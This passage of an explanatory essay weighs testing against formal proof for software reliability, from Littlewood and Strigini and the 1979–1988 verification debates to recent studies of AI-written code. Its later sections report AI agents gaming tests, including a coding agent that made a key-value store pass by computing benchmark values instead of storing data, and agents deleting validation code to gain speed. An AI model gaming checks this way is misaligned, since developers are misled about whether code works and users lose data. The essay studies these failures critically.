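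A more promising idea was to have three teams write the program separately, then run all three versions and take the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are hard for every team. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, engineers would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program.

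These results limit what anyone can know about software before using it, and a team could meet the aviation target without being able to show it. One way around this is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, and the industry also relied on separate safety mechanisms. By the 3/p rule, supporting a lower failure rate than that takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible on a simulator. Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the oracle are right. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the available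 evidence.

### Adding proofs to the record

A proof does not give a failure rate of one in a million, or any other rate above zero. It gives a reason to think that the program has no faults of a certain kind, which Littlewood and Strigini describe as evidence for a "probability of perfection". Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show how to combine this with testing. Let f be the probability that the software has no faults that matter, as judged from proofs, reviews and other checks made without running it. Let q be the probability that it fails on a given run if it does have such faults. The chance of n runs without a failure is then

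f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n.

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but f stays where it is.

Suppose a program has completed 3,000 clean runs and its users want a million more. Applied to runs instead of hours, the formula for an observer with no prior knowledge gives a chance of 3,000/1,003,000, or about 0.3%. But if the assessors had good reason, before the test, to give the program a 90% chance of being free of faults, the chance of a million more clean runs is at least 90%, whatever q is.

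Testing is still useful here because the program may be faulty, and if it is, a clean record makes frequent failures unlikely. Rushby and colleagues use this to explain how aircraft certification can work. Flight tests might supply a thousand flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million. On their account, the test flights and the assurance work justify only the first few months of service with a few aircraft. The record from those months then justifies the next few months with a larger fleet, and so on.

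The possibility that a program has no faults also affects how to interpret a very long series of tests without failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that the test inputs happened to be easy. If the assessor is sure the program has faults, more tests without failures can strengthen that suspicion and lower confidence in the program. If the assessor accepts that the program might have no faults, that possibility could also explain the results, and more tests without failures cannot lower confidence.

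The value of f is the weak point. Rushby and colleagues suggested estimating it by asking certifiers, or by counting how many systems assessed in the same way had never failed. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such figures, an estimate of a 90% chance of perfection is mostly judgement.

### Accuracy on a test set

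AI developers usually report the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, which is also a statistical claim about behaviour. A bound that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the number of questions needed. If someone draws n questions independently from some distribution, the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the model's true accuracy on that distribution by ε or more is at most

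2e^(−2nε²).

For an error of one percentage point, ε is 0.01. Setting the bound equal to 5% gives n = ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 questions. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Because the bound holds for any accuracy, it overstates the number needed for a model that is nearly always right. But a larger sample doesn't help if users ask different kinds of questions from the testers, or if the developers have tuned the model to the test.

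An average also doesn't show how the errors are spread. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. From the same answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 95.6% to 80.5%.

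Some of this drop occurs simply because 16 answers give a model 16 chances to fail. If the answers were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that because their errors cluster. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Repeated answers to one question are therefore not the independent runs that the 3/p rule requires, and 3,000 right answers to the same question are very little evidence of how a model will do on a different one.

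None of these figures is a failure rate for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses but does not match any user's operational profile. The scores also depend heavily on the mix of questions. On the 16-answer measure, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on families without images and 64% to 89% on families with them. The oracle was another AI model. A second model audited the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. The audit did not cover the answers marked correct, where a grading mistake would hide a failure.

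### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has some of the strongest behavioural evidence of reliability for any AI system, drawn from the miles its cars have driven. There is no formal proof that the cars avoid injuring people, and proofs about the neural networks that such cars use have their own difficulties. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. The distance was 271 million miles, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026).

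If 841 fewer injury crashes is an 82% reduction, the cars had about 185, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. If crashes happen independently, chance would rarely move a count of 185 by more than about 27 either way, so it does not explain the difference. The count also reflects everything that affected the cars on the road, including worn tyres, rain and other people's driving.

The comparison with human drivers is easier to question, because the number of crashes they would have had is an estimate, and here it came from the company itself. An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. But the gap varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study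 finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The city is part of the operational profile, so these figures are a poor guide to how the cars would perform in a city with different streets or weather.

Good records are also hard to get. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking when it shouldn't or by not braking when it should. If the log doesn't record which, even a calculation meant to be cautious can give a dangerously optimistic answer, according to Salako and Muhammad (2026) in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.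 Even with a more detailed log, engineers still face the oracle problem of deciding whether the car acted correctly. When a car brakes and nothing happens, they have to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked, usually in a simulation.

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so the same mileage provides less evidence about them. Even with no deaths in 271 million miles, the 3/p rule would support only the claim that the death rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for all driving in the United States. Changing the software reduces the evidence further, because the new version starts with no miles. Salako and Muhammad describe methods for carrying evidence over from the old version, but some of these require assuming that the change was an improvement.

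## The view that a proof is about a model and not a running machine

A proof covers only what someone has put into mathematical form, whereas Waymo's crash record also reflects the effects of rain and worn tyres. Some critics of program proof concluded that a proof is always about a model, a simplified description of the program, the machine and their surroundings. On this view, only experience can show whether the real machine behaves like the model. The main arguments for this view appeared between 1979 and 1988 and start from quite different premises.

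### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that a proof does not persuade mathematicians by itself. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues, and writes it up if they find it believable. Referees then read it. Other mathematicians restate the theorem in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own work, and mistakes come to light along the way. This can be slow. Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. In the 1970s, an American and a Japanese group of topologists produced proofs of contradictory results, exchanged them, and could not find each other's errors. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group's proof supported the American result.

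De Millo and colleagues thought that program proofs would never get this treatment, because they are long, shallow and dull: "Nobody is ever going to read it." They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would have to either take the result on faith or disbelieve it.

They were right that hardly anyone reads such proofs, but their conclusion follows only if reading is the only way to catch a mistake in a proof. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of letters that the same journal printed six months later, the computer scientist W. D. Maurer compared verifiers with compilers. Programmers trust a compiler though nobody reads the machine code it produces. Length and dullness make a proof hard for a person to check but hardly affect a proof checker.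 Some of the social process survives, because people read, criticise and reimplement the checker's kernel. That work applies to every proof the kernel accepts, so nobody has to repeat it for each program.

In another letter, Leslie Lamport wrote that he did not believe a theorem's correctness should be "decided by a general election". He compared programmers who only run tests to geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on some diagrams.

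Maurer also denied that program proofs excite nobody. A colleague of his could not show that an 11-line sorting program always finishes. The program moves along a list of 100 numbers, swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, and steps back after a swap, so its position I goes up and down. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting U, the number of all pairs in the wrong order and not just neighbouring ones. He drove back to tell his colleague. The quantity that works is

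2U − I + 99.

A step forward without a swap raises I by 1, so the total falls by 1. A swap lowers U by 1, which takes 2 off the total, and the step back adds 1, so the total again falls by 1. A swap at the very start of the list moves the program forward, and the total falls by 3. The total can never go below zero, so the program must stop. De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer had supported their argument, because people enjoy thinking about a small, clean algorithm but nobody would give the same attention to a report writer buried in a company's accounting software. They are probably right, but this matters much less when a machine does the checking.

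Some of the paper's predictions were wrong. It said that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for real software, but the seL4 kernel now has a machine-checked proof. It also said there was no reason why proving a modified program should be easier than proving the original, but the AI agents that sped up lean-zip repaired its existing proof after each change. In a later note on his own *Letter to the Editor*, Lamport complained that the paper had set a reasonable engineering approach against a view of verification that only its most naive proponents held, though he conceded that there were "quite a few" of them.

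De Millo and colleagues' "fundamental logical objection" has lasted better. They argued that people's wishes for a program are informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step. Maurer agreed. He distinguished program correctness (whether a program meets its specification) from specification correctness (whether the specification is what the users wanted), and thought that only program correctness could be proved.

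People therefore still have to read the specification, even when a proof checker replaces the human readers of the proof. Someone had to read lean-zip's theorem to notice the limit on file size. That theorem is short, but many specifications are long. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A full specification of that payroll would be about as tedious as the proofs they complained about, and their argument about what people are willing to read applies to it almost unchanged.

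### What a model leaves out

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, Smith (1985) thought a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm, because a specification written for that system would probably have left out the moon, as the program did.

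Smith argued that a computer works on descriptions, and that every description belongs to a model that ignores most of the world. Some traffic lights, for example, detect waiting traffic by its metal, and bicycles don't contain enough metal to trigger them. Logic supplies an exact theory of how a program relates to a model, but no comparable theory covers how a model relates to the world, and Smith wrote that systems commonly fail in this second relationship. A so-called proof of correctness shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and to stop using the word "correctness".

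He gave the example of a program that splits a number C into two factors. The specification asks for numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets the specification, tries it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then adds to the specification that neither A nor B may be 1. The next version could return −1 and −14 and still meet its specification.

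Smith went too far when he wrote that a mismatch gives no more reason to trust the specification than the program. His example of a specification for milk deliveries is a single sentence: deliver once to each store, by the shortest route. The matching program lists every turn. A person can judge the sentence at a glance, so if the two disagree, the mistake is probably in the program. Smith's claim is more plausible for specifications that are as long as the programs they describe.

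Smith saw that his argument also counts against much testing, because a simulation, too, compares a program with a model. If testers had fed the Thule system simulated missiles and aircraft, they would have missed the moon, as a proof would have. Running the real radar while the moon rose exposed the problem. Smith expected every program to go through trials like that before anyone relied on it, and he regarded a proof as "at best added insurance". He worried most about systems that nobody could try out, such as the missile shield then planned in the United States. Its software would need an estimated ten million lines of code, and only a nuclear attack could test it fully.

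The gap between model and world is much wider for some programs than for others. McCarthy (2009), in *What is a proof?*, wrote that De Millo and colleagues and many of their opponents had confused two kinds of specification. An input-output specification, like the one for the absolute-value function, can be verified using only facts about the programming language and the program's functions. A specification of what a program achieves in the world, such as a missile warning system reporting every real attack and nothing else, also depends on facts about the world, "some of which may even be social". A proof can therefore establish nearly all of what is required of the absolute-value function, but only a small part of what is required of the warning system.

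### What a physical machine will do

Smith thought proofs of relative consistency were useful, but the philosopher James Fetzer denied that anyone could verify a program at all. In *Program verification: the very idea*, Fetzer (1988) distinguished programs from algorithms. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, such as division by repeated subtraction, and people can prove things about it. A program, as Fetzer used the word, makes a physical machine do something, and people can learn what that machine will do only from experience. A faulty chip can make a flawless program print a wrong answer. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

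Fetzer's article caused an uproar. A year later, the logician Jon Barwise (1989) reported in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that some letter-writers had accused Fetzer of knowing nothing about program verification, while others had attacked the journal's editor for publishing him. When Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) sent a joint letter, Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten" and accused them of killing the messenger.

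Barwise quotes a more useful letter from Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith). They considered the AND gate, a circuit that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Physical gates do not always behave like the mathematical function, but the difference is small. They argued that if a difference of that size made mathematics useless for describing machines, it would also make physical science impossible.

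Barwise agreed that program verification has the same limit as the rest of applied mathematics. A conclusion about a real machine needs two premises:

1. In the model, every run that starts with the precondition true ends with the postcondition true.
2. The real machine behaves like the model in every respect that matters here.

A proof can establish premise 1, but only experience can support premise 2, and Fetzer was right that the conclusion can be no more certain than premise 2. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will stand is in the same position.

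The proof is still useful because it spares the user from having to trust the program's own logic, which perhaps nobody else has ever tested. The user must still trust the processor and the compiler, but a great many other programs exercise those every day. Java's absolute-value function returns a negative number for one input even on a perfect machine, so experience with the reliability of the hardware would never have revealed the problem.

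In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) offers a much shorter refutation of Fetzer's claim that program verification is impossible. If the specification is a statement that is true whatever happens, a one-step proof shows that any program meets it, even one running on real hardware, so program verification is possible. This refutes the claim as worded, but only with a vacuous proof, one whose statement is too weak to be useful. Fetzer could restrict his claim to specifications that someone might care about.

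Barwise thought that people on both sides committed what he called the Fallacy of Identification, which is to treat a model as if it were the thing it models. The dispute over a quotation from Hoare shows how easily this happens. Fetzer and Barwise had both quoted his 1969 claim that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to say that they had omitted the words "in any given environment". Barwise apologised but thought the missing words didn't settle the dispute, because an environment can be either a machine's real surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer's objection applies if Hoare meant the real surroundings. If he meant the description, the claim is true, but its usefulness depends on how accurate the description is.

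Few specialists now defend the position that Fetzer attacked. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) replies that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The Maryland course notes on Dafny make that claim, but seL4's maintainers still test the kernel. One of them, Gerwin Klein, told Paulson that they test its timing, the configurations and assumptions that the proof does not cover, and whether its interface is what they intended.

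Exaggerated claims about a proof led to a lawsuit over Viper, a microprocessor that researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed for safety-critical uses. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes the case in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), his history of these disputes. Publicity for Viper said that its design had been mathematically proved. Avra Cohn, who had worked on the proof at Cambridge, objected in print that this claimed far more than she had shown, since her work related formal descriptions of the chip to one another. (The ten researchers had recommended her technical report to Fetzer's readers.) Charter Technologies, which was licensed to sell Viper, sued the ministry in 1991 over its claims about the proof. The company went into liquidation before a court could decide what counts as a proof.

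Barwise worried mainly about modelling the parts of the system other than the computer. To show that an air-traffic control system will do its job, someone has to model the computer, the airspace and the controllers, including what the controllers believe about the program and how well they can use a mouse. Modelling the computer, he wrote, is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling the rest. Premise 2 is therefore fairly safe to assume about a processor, but much less so about people.

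### Knowing a theorem from a computer's report

Even Fetzer accepted that people can prove things about algorithms. But when a machine checks a proof, a person usually sees only a message that the checker accepted it, and the proof may be far too long to read. Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification does not depend on experience, as with 2 + 2 = 4, and empirical if it does, as with the boiling point of water. A theorem about a program is mathematics, but the message is an event in a physical machine, so it is not obvious whether someone who relies on the message knows the theorem a priori or empirically.

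Thomas Tymoczko raised this question in 1979, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. Three years earlier, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the theorem that Kempe had failed to prove. They showed that the smallest map to need five colours, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that such a map could contain none of them.

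Tymoczko argued that mathematicians can survey an ordinary proof, meaning they can read all of it and see for themselves that it works. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the proof of the four-colour theorem. People believed it because they had evidence that the machine and its programs were reliable, much as they believe an experiment's result because they trust the instruments. He concluded that the theorem is known empirically, and that accepting it as proved changes what the word "proof" means. He imagined a community of mathematicians on Mars who come to accept some results only because a brilliant colleague called Simon vouches for them. Tymoczko saw a similar appeal to authority in the use of a computer, though he thought people have good evidence for trusting computers.

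One difficulty with his standard is that it makes a lot of older mathematics empirical too. Someone doing a long calculation by hand can't hold all of it in mind at once and relies on paper and memory. The topologists in De Millo and colleagues' story relied on the weight of evidence because neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof.

Tyler Burge took the opposite view in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He distinguished what a person needs in order to get a belief from what justifies it. Reading a proof takes eyesight and following a long one takes memory, but the reliability of those faculties is not a premise of the proof. Burge held that people have a similar default right to believe a statement they understand when someone presents it to them as true, unless they have a reason for doubt. They can do so without first having evidence that the source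 is reliable. He extended this to computers, because he took their intelligible output as a sign that it ultimately comes from rational people. A person could then know the four-colour theorem a priori from a computer's report. For Burge, a priori knowledge does not have to be certain, and learning of a bug in the program would remove the right to believe the report.

Burge's account suits a reader who has no particular reason for suspicion. It helps less when the reader has a reason, for example when an AI has made so many attempts at a proof that it might have hit on a flaw in the checker. People then look for evidence about the checker by auditing its kernel or running a second checker, so their knowledge depends on experience in the way Tymoczko described.

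If Tymoczko is right, proofs and tests both require trusting a machine, but a correctly checked proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas a correctly run test covers only one. If a random hardware fault makes a checker accept an invalid proof once in a million runs, two runs on separate machines with independent faults would both accept it once in a trillion. Rerunning a test also guards against such faults, but gives no evidence about untried inputs. Repeat runs would not expose a mistake in the checker itself, so people write separate checkers, although Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can share mistakes.

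The four-colour theorem shows how the evidence can improve. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the whole theorem, including the part done by computer, and the proof checker Coq accepted it. On Tymoczko's account, our knowledge of the theorem is still empirical, because nobody has surveyed every step. But it now depends mainly on a general-purpose kernel that people had already used for many other proofs, rather than on programs written for this one problem.

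If Burge is right, someone who reads that a checker has accepted a proof can know a priori that the program, as a mathematical object, meets its specification. What a particular laptop will print tomorrow remains an empirical question, because premise 2 is about a physical machine. Burge's argument would also allow a priori knowledge without a proof. Suppose a computer works out from a language's formal semantics what a program does with the input 5, as Regehr suggests in *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness*, and reports the result 5. A reader could then know this result a priori, but only for the input 5.

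## Whether passing tests predicts behaviour on untested inputs

Researchers can partly measure how well a program's test results predict its behaviour on untested inputs. They can collect programs that passed their tests, examine them more closely, and count how many are wrong.

### Programs that passed and were wrong

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced EvalPlus, was an early study of this kind for AI-written code. It added tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that developers then often used to measure language models. HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per problem on average. ChatGPT suggested more inputs, a program altered these to make many others, and a reference solution supplied the correct outputs. With about 80 times as many tests, the models' scores fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how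 many attempts a model got at each problem.

ChatGPT wrote a program that was supposed to return the numbers that two lists share, in increasing order and without repeats. The program sorted the numbers and then converted them to a Python set, which removes repeats but does not keep the order. It passed HumanEval's tests because sets of small numbers often come out in order. But given two lists that both contained 6, 8 and 1, it returned 8, 1, 6.

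*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examines repairs to real software rather than exercises like HumanEval's. It starts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent reads an issue and edits the project's code, and it succeeds if the edited code passes tests the agent never saw. In a typical task, only one of these tests checks the new behaviour, while about 50 others check that nothing else broke.

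Ma and colleagues also gave each task a formal specification. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib was cutting off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification requires every point to lie within the edges and each edge to touch at least one point. Proving a whole project correct was not feasible, so an AI pipeline translated only the changed functions into a language that a prover could handle. The pipeline stated assumptions about the unchanged functions they call, then generated inputs to try to violate those assumptions. The prover had to accept the correct repair and reject the original buggy code. Because the proofs apply to a translation of the repair, the pipeline also compared the translation with the real Python code on at least 100,000 inputs.

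Without any of this help, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote repairs that passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 tasks (85.0%). For each of those repairs, an AI auditor tried to write a new test that the repair would fail and the project's own fix would pass. It succeeded for 134 of them, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues describe this as about a quarter of the repairs that passed, but 134 is about a quarter of all 500 tasks (26.8%).

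That count came from writing more tests, not from the proofs. It could be too high, because an issue written in ordinary English often allows more than one reasonable behaviour, and a repair might differ from the project's fix on an input the issue never mentioned. It could also be too low, because the auditor may have missed some bad inputs.

The specifications mattered in a later experiment. When Ma and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 the correct formal specification and a prover, an average of 95.1% of its repairs passed the hidden tests, and nearly all of those also had an accepted proof (94.2% of tasks). When they gave it the same requirements in structured English, 97.8% passed the hidden tests but only 80.0% survived the auditor. The comparison is not exact, since a prover judged one group and an auditor the other. Still, the same hidden tests seem to have been a much better guide to untested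 inputs when the agent had also had to satisfy a prover. (The benefit disappeared when the agent had to write the specification itself.)

### Wrong programs that a contest site accepted

Programming contests have stricter tests. On the contest site AtCoder, experts write a hidden test suite for each problem, and the site accepts only programs that pass all of it. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 20,375 accepted programs written by people for 106 problems, using new tests written by five AI agents. Each agent saw only the problem statement and one accepted solution, and tried to find inputs that would expose a wrong program.

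A program that fails a new test may still be right, because the test may be wrong. Xie and colleagues therefore took the expected output from eight accepted solutions, and settled disagreements with slow programs that try every possibility. They also threw out any input that broke the rules of the problem. If a problem promises a network without loops, for example, it doesn't matter what a program does when the network has one. This step cleared 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs, more than the number finally found to be wrong.

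That number was 906, or 4.4% of the accepted programs. People reviewed a sample of 203 findings and overturned none. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers did not look for legal inputs that might have exposed errors in the programs they cleared.

The rate is far below the 31.5% for Opus 4.8's repairs, but this doesn't show that people write more reliable code than AI. A contest problem states exactly what the output must be, and its test writers try to catch wrong solutions. In SWE-bench, a single new test often decides whether a repair counts as correct.

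These mistakes can also spread into AI systems. Xie and colleagues point out that developers use the verdicts of contest sites to choose training examples and to reward models during training. A model can then receive a reward for an incorrect program.

### Programs that pass every test but have no proof

Researchers can also check behaviour beyond the tests by requiring a proof. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents receive a specification and write the program, its loop invariants and its proof together. An automatic solver handles the easier proof obligations, and the agents prove the rest in Lean. As the agents made more attempts, the share of problems with a program that passed the tests rose quickly to nearly 100%, while the share with a finished proof rose much more slowly. The best runs, with Claude Opus 4.5, solved 74.1% of the Verina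 problem set and 62.1% of the Clever-Loom set.

A program without a proof may still be correct, so the gap between the two curves is not a count of hidden bugs. Some of Verina's specifications, for example, were impossible to meet because their preconditions allowed an input for which no output satisfied the postcondition. WybeCoder let agents prove that a specification was impossible instead of writing a program, and they did so for 12 of Verina's 189 problems. The figure of 74.1% counts these 12 as solved, so the agents proved a program correct for about 68% of the problems.

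The choice of prover makes a large difference too. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote matching specifications of 77 textbook algorithms and data structures for Dafny, Lean and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the requested algorithm with an accepted proof for 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. The model wrote a new program each time, so some of the Lean programs may have been worse. But Zhao and colleagues found that models often got stuck in Lean searching for the right proof steps, and sometimes cited lemmas that do not exist.

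WybeCoder's agents also failed to prove a version of Quicksort, a sorting method that Hoare published in 1961 and programmers have used ever since. That failure isn't evidence that Quicksort is wrong. The share of problems with a correct program is at least the share with a proof and at most the share with a program that passes the tests. For WybeCoder these two limits were far apart, and the true share could be anywhere between them. Newer models have probably raised the lower limit since then.

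### Choosing a program because it passed

The 3/p rule, which turns a number of clean runs into a failure rate, assumes that the developer chose the program first and then drew the tests at random from the inputs it will receive in use. In AI coding, however, the tests often exist first, an agent writes many programs, and the developer keeps one that passes.

Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, independently of one another, and each fails once in a thousand runs. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests, so the chance that at least one passes is

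1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

The developer will almost certainly end up with a program that has 3,000 clean runs and is exactly as unreliable as the rest.

If the developer knows how many programs there were, it is easy to correct for this. Among N programs with a failure rate of p or worse, the chance that any of them passes n tests is at most N(1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n ≈ (3 + ln N)/p.

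For p = 1/1,000, choosing among 100 programs raises the requirement from about 3,000 tests to about 7,600, and choosing among a million raises it to about 16,800. Selection alone does limited harm because the requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of programs.

The correction works only if the programs do not depend on the tests. This condition still holds when an agent learns only that an attempt failed and stops at the first one that passes, because it is working through a list of attempts it would have made whatever the tests were. But an agent that can see which tests failed, or can read the tests, may write its next program to fit them. In the extreme case, the program contains a table of the right answers to the tests. It would pass them whatever it did on other inputs, so its passes are no evidence about those inputs. Adding more tests that the agent can see does not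 help, because the agent can add their answers to the table.

In such a case, the tests are no longer a random sample of use, even if they started as one. Drawing new tests after fixing the program makes the original rule apply again.

### A competition for fast matrix programs

A programming competition in the summer of 2026 shows how much results on known tests can differ from results on new ones. GPU MODE, a community of people who program graphics chips, invited entrants "and your agents" to write fast programs for QR factorisation, a common operation in scientific computing. It writes a matrix A as a product QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular to each other and have length one, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Because computers round their results, the competition's checker allowed small errors in how closely QR matched A and in how close Q's columns were to being perpendicular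 and of length one.

The winning entry ran 107 times faster than the competition's baseline, which used a standard NVIDIA routine. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, audited the five leading entries, all of which had passed 22 preliminary test cases and 12 scored ones. They ran each entry on 1,050 cases from the organisers' generator, using the same checker and chip model. In order of rank, the entries failed 155, 46, 327, 3 and 357 of these. The baseline failed none, so the new cases were not unreasonably hard.

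Selection from many attempts does not explain this. If the competition's 34 cases had been drawn at random from the same range as the audit's, a program that fails 34% of the time, as the fifth entry did, would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. One entrant reported running nearly 2,000 experiments with coding agents in fifteen days. Even 2,000 independent attempts at that failure rate would have had about a 1 in 700 chance of producing a program that passed all 34 cases.

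The code suggests a better explanation. At the sizes the competition scored, four of the five entries checked whether a matrix looked like one of the kinds the test generator produced and, if so, ran code written for that kind. One entry inspected four matrices from a batch and, if they matched a certain pattern, processed only 768 of their 1,024 columns. Special methods for special matrices are normal in numerical software, and the competition rewarded speed. But these special cases came from the test generator, and a user's matrices may look quite different.

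The fourth-placed entry had only three failures. It used its own fast methods for some matrices and a standard routine for the rest, and all three failures came from its own methods. The hundreds of passes on the standard routine were therefore no evidence about the new part of the program.

Fountoulakis and colleagues also audited the other three competitions that GPU MODE held that summer, including an earlier one for QR. All 20 leading entries across the four competitions had passed their scored cases, but 18 failed on further inputs. It is not known how much of this code AI wrote, though some entrants said they used agents heavily, and two said they were new to QR.

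### A database that did not store data

New inputs from the same generator exposed the faults in the matrix programs. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which such inputs would not have helped. A coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name, called a key, and returns it on request. The agent's version passed every correctness test and handled six times as many requests per second by no longer storing the values.

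The benchmark generated its values by a predictable rule. When a test read a value, the program used that rule to work out what the benchmark must have written, and returned the result. A million more tests from the same benchmark would all have passed, and the 3/p rule would have put the failure rate below three in a million. That figure would have been right for the benchmark's inputs, but the program would have lost customer data that the benchmark's rule could not predict, such as an address or a photograph.

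Krentsel and colleagues point to two omissions: the test data did not resemble real data, and nobody had written down that a database must store whatever its users give it, because this seemed too obvious to mention. Tests with unpredictable values would have shown that this program was wrong, as would an attempt to prove that the database returns the last value saved under a key, for every possible value.

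It is hard to know how often agents behave this way. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) sorts 982 failed attempts to speed up software according to why they failed. In nearly half, the agent's changes were correct but made the system no faster. Some agents gained speed by removing code that validated data or recorded what the system was doing. The benchmark's rules prohibited this, so those attempts scored zero. A developer who checked only for speed and correct output might have accepted them.

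### Better tests

These results are a stronger argument against relying on a few known tests than against testing itself. In EvalPlus, SWE-Proof, the AtCoder audit and the matrix competition, further testing exposed the wrong programs. Someone who does this further testing before releasing a program, and keeps the new tests from whoever writes it, can remove many of the faults.

The choice of inputs matters as well as their number. Xie and colleagues also ran their agents' tests on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected. The official suites caught 93.6% of them, not counting programs that were merely too slow. The agents' suites, limited to 50 inputs per problem, caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, while the same number of random inputs caught about 83%. The official and agents' suites also missed different programs, so using both is better than using either alone. One agent's tests missed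 1,136 rejected programs that the official tests caught, but exposed 589 wrong programs that the official tests had accepted.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) found no sign that AI writes worse tests than people do when it also writes the code. Leith compared tests from Django and Pandas, two large projects written mainly by people, with tests from a smaller tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had built over several weeks. For each test added with a code change, he undid the change and checked whether the test now failed. 96.6% of the AI-written tests failed, as did 97.7% of Django's and 95.4% of Pandas's.

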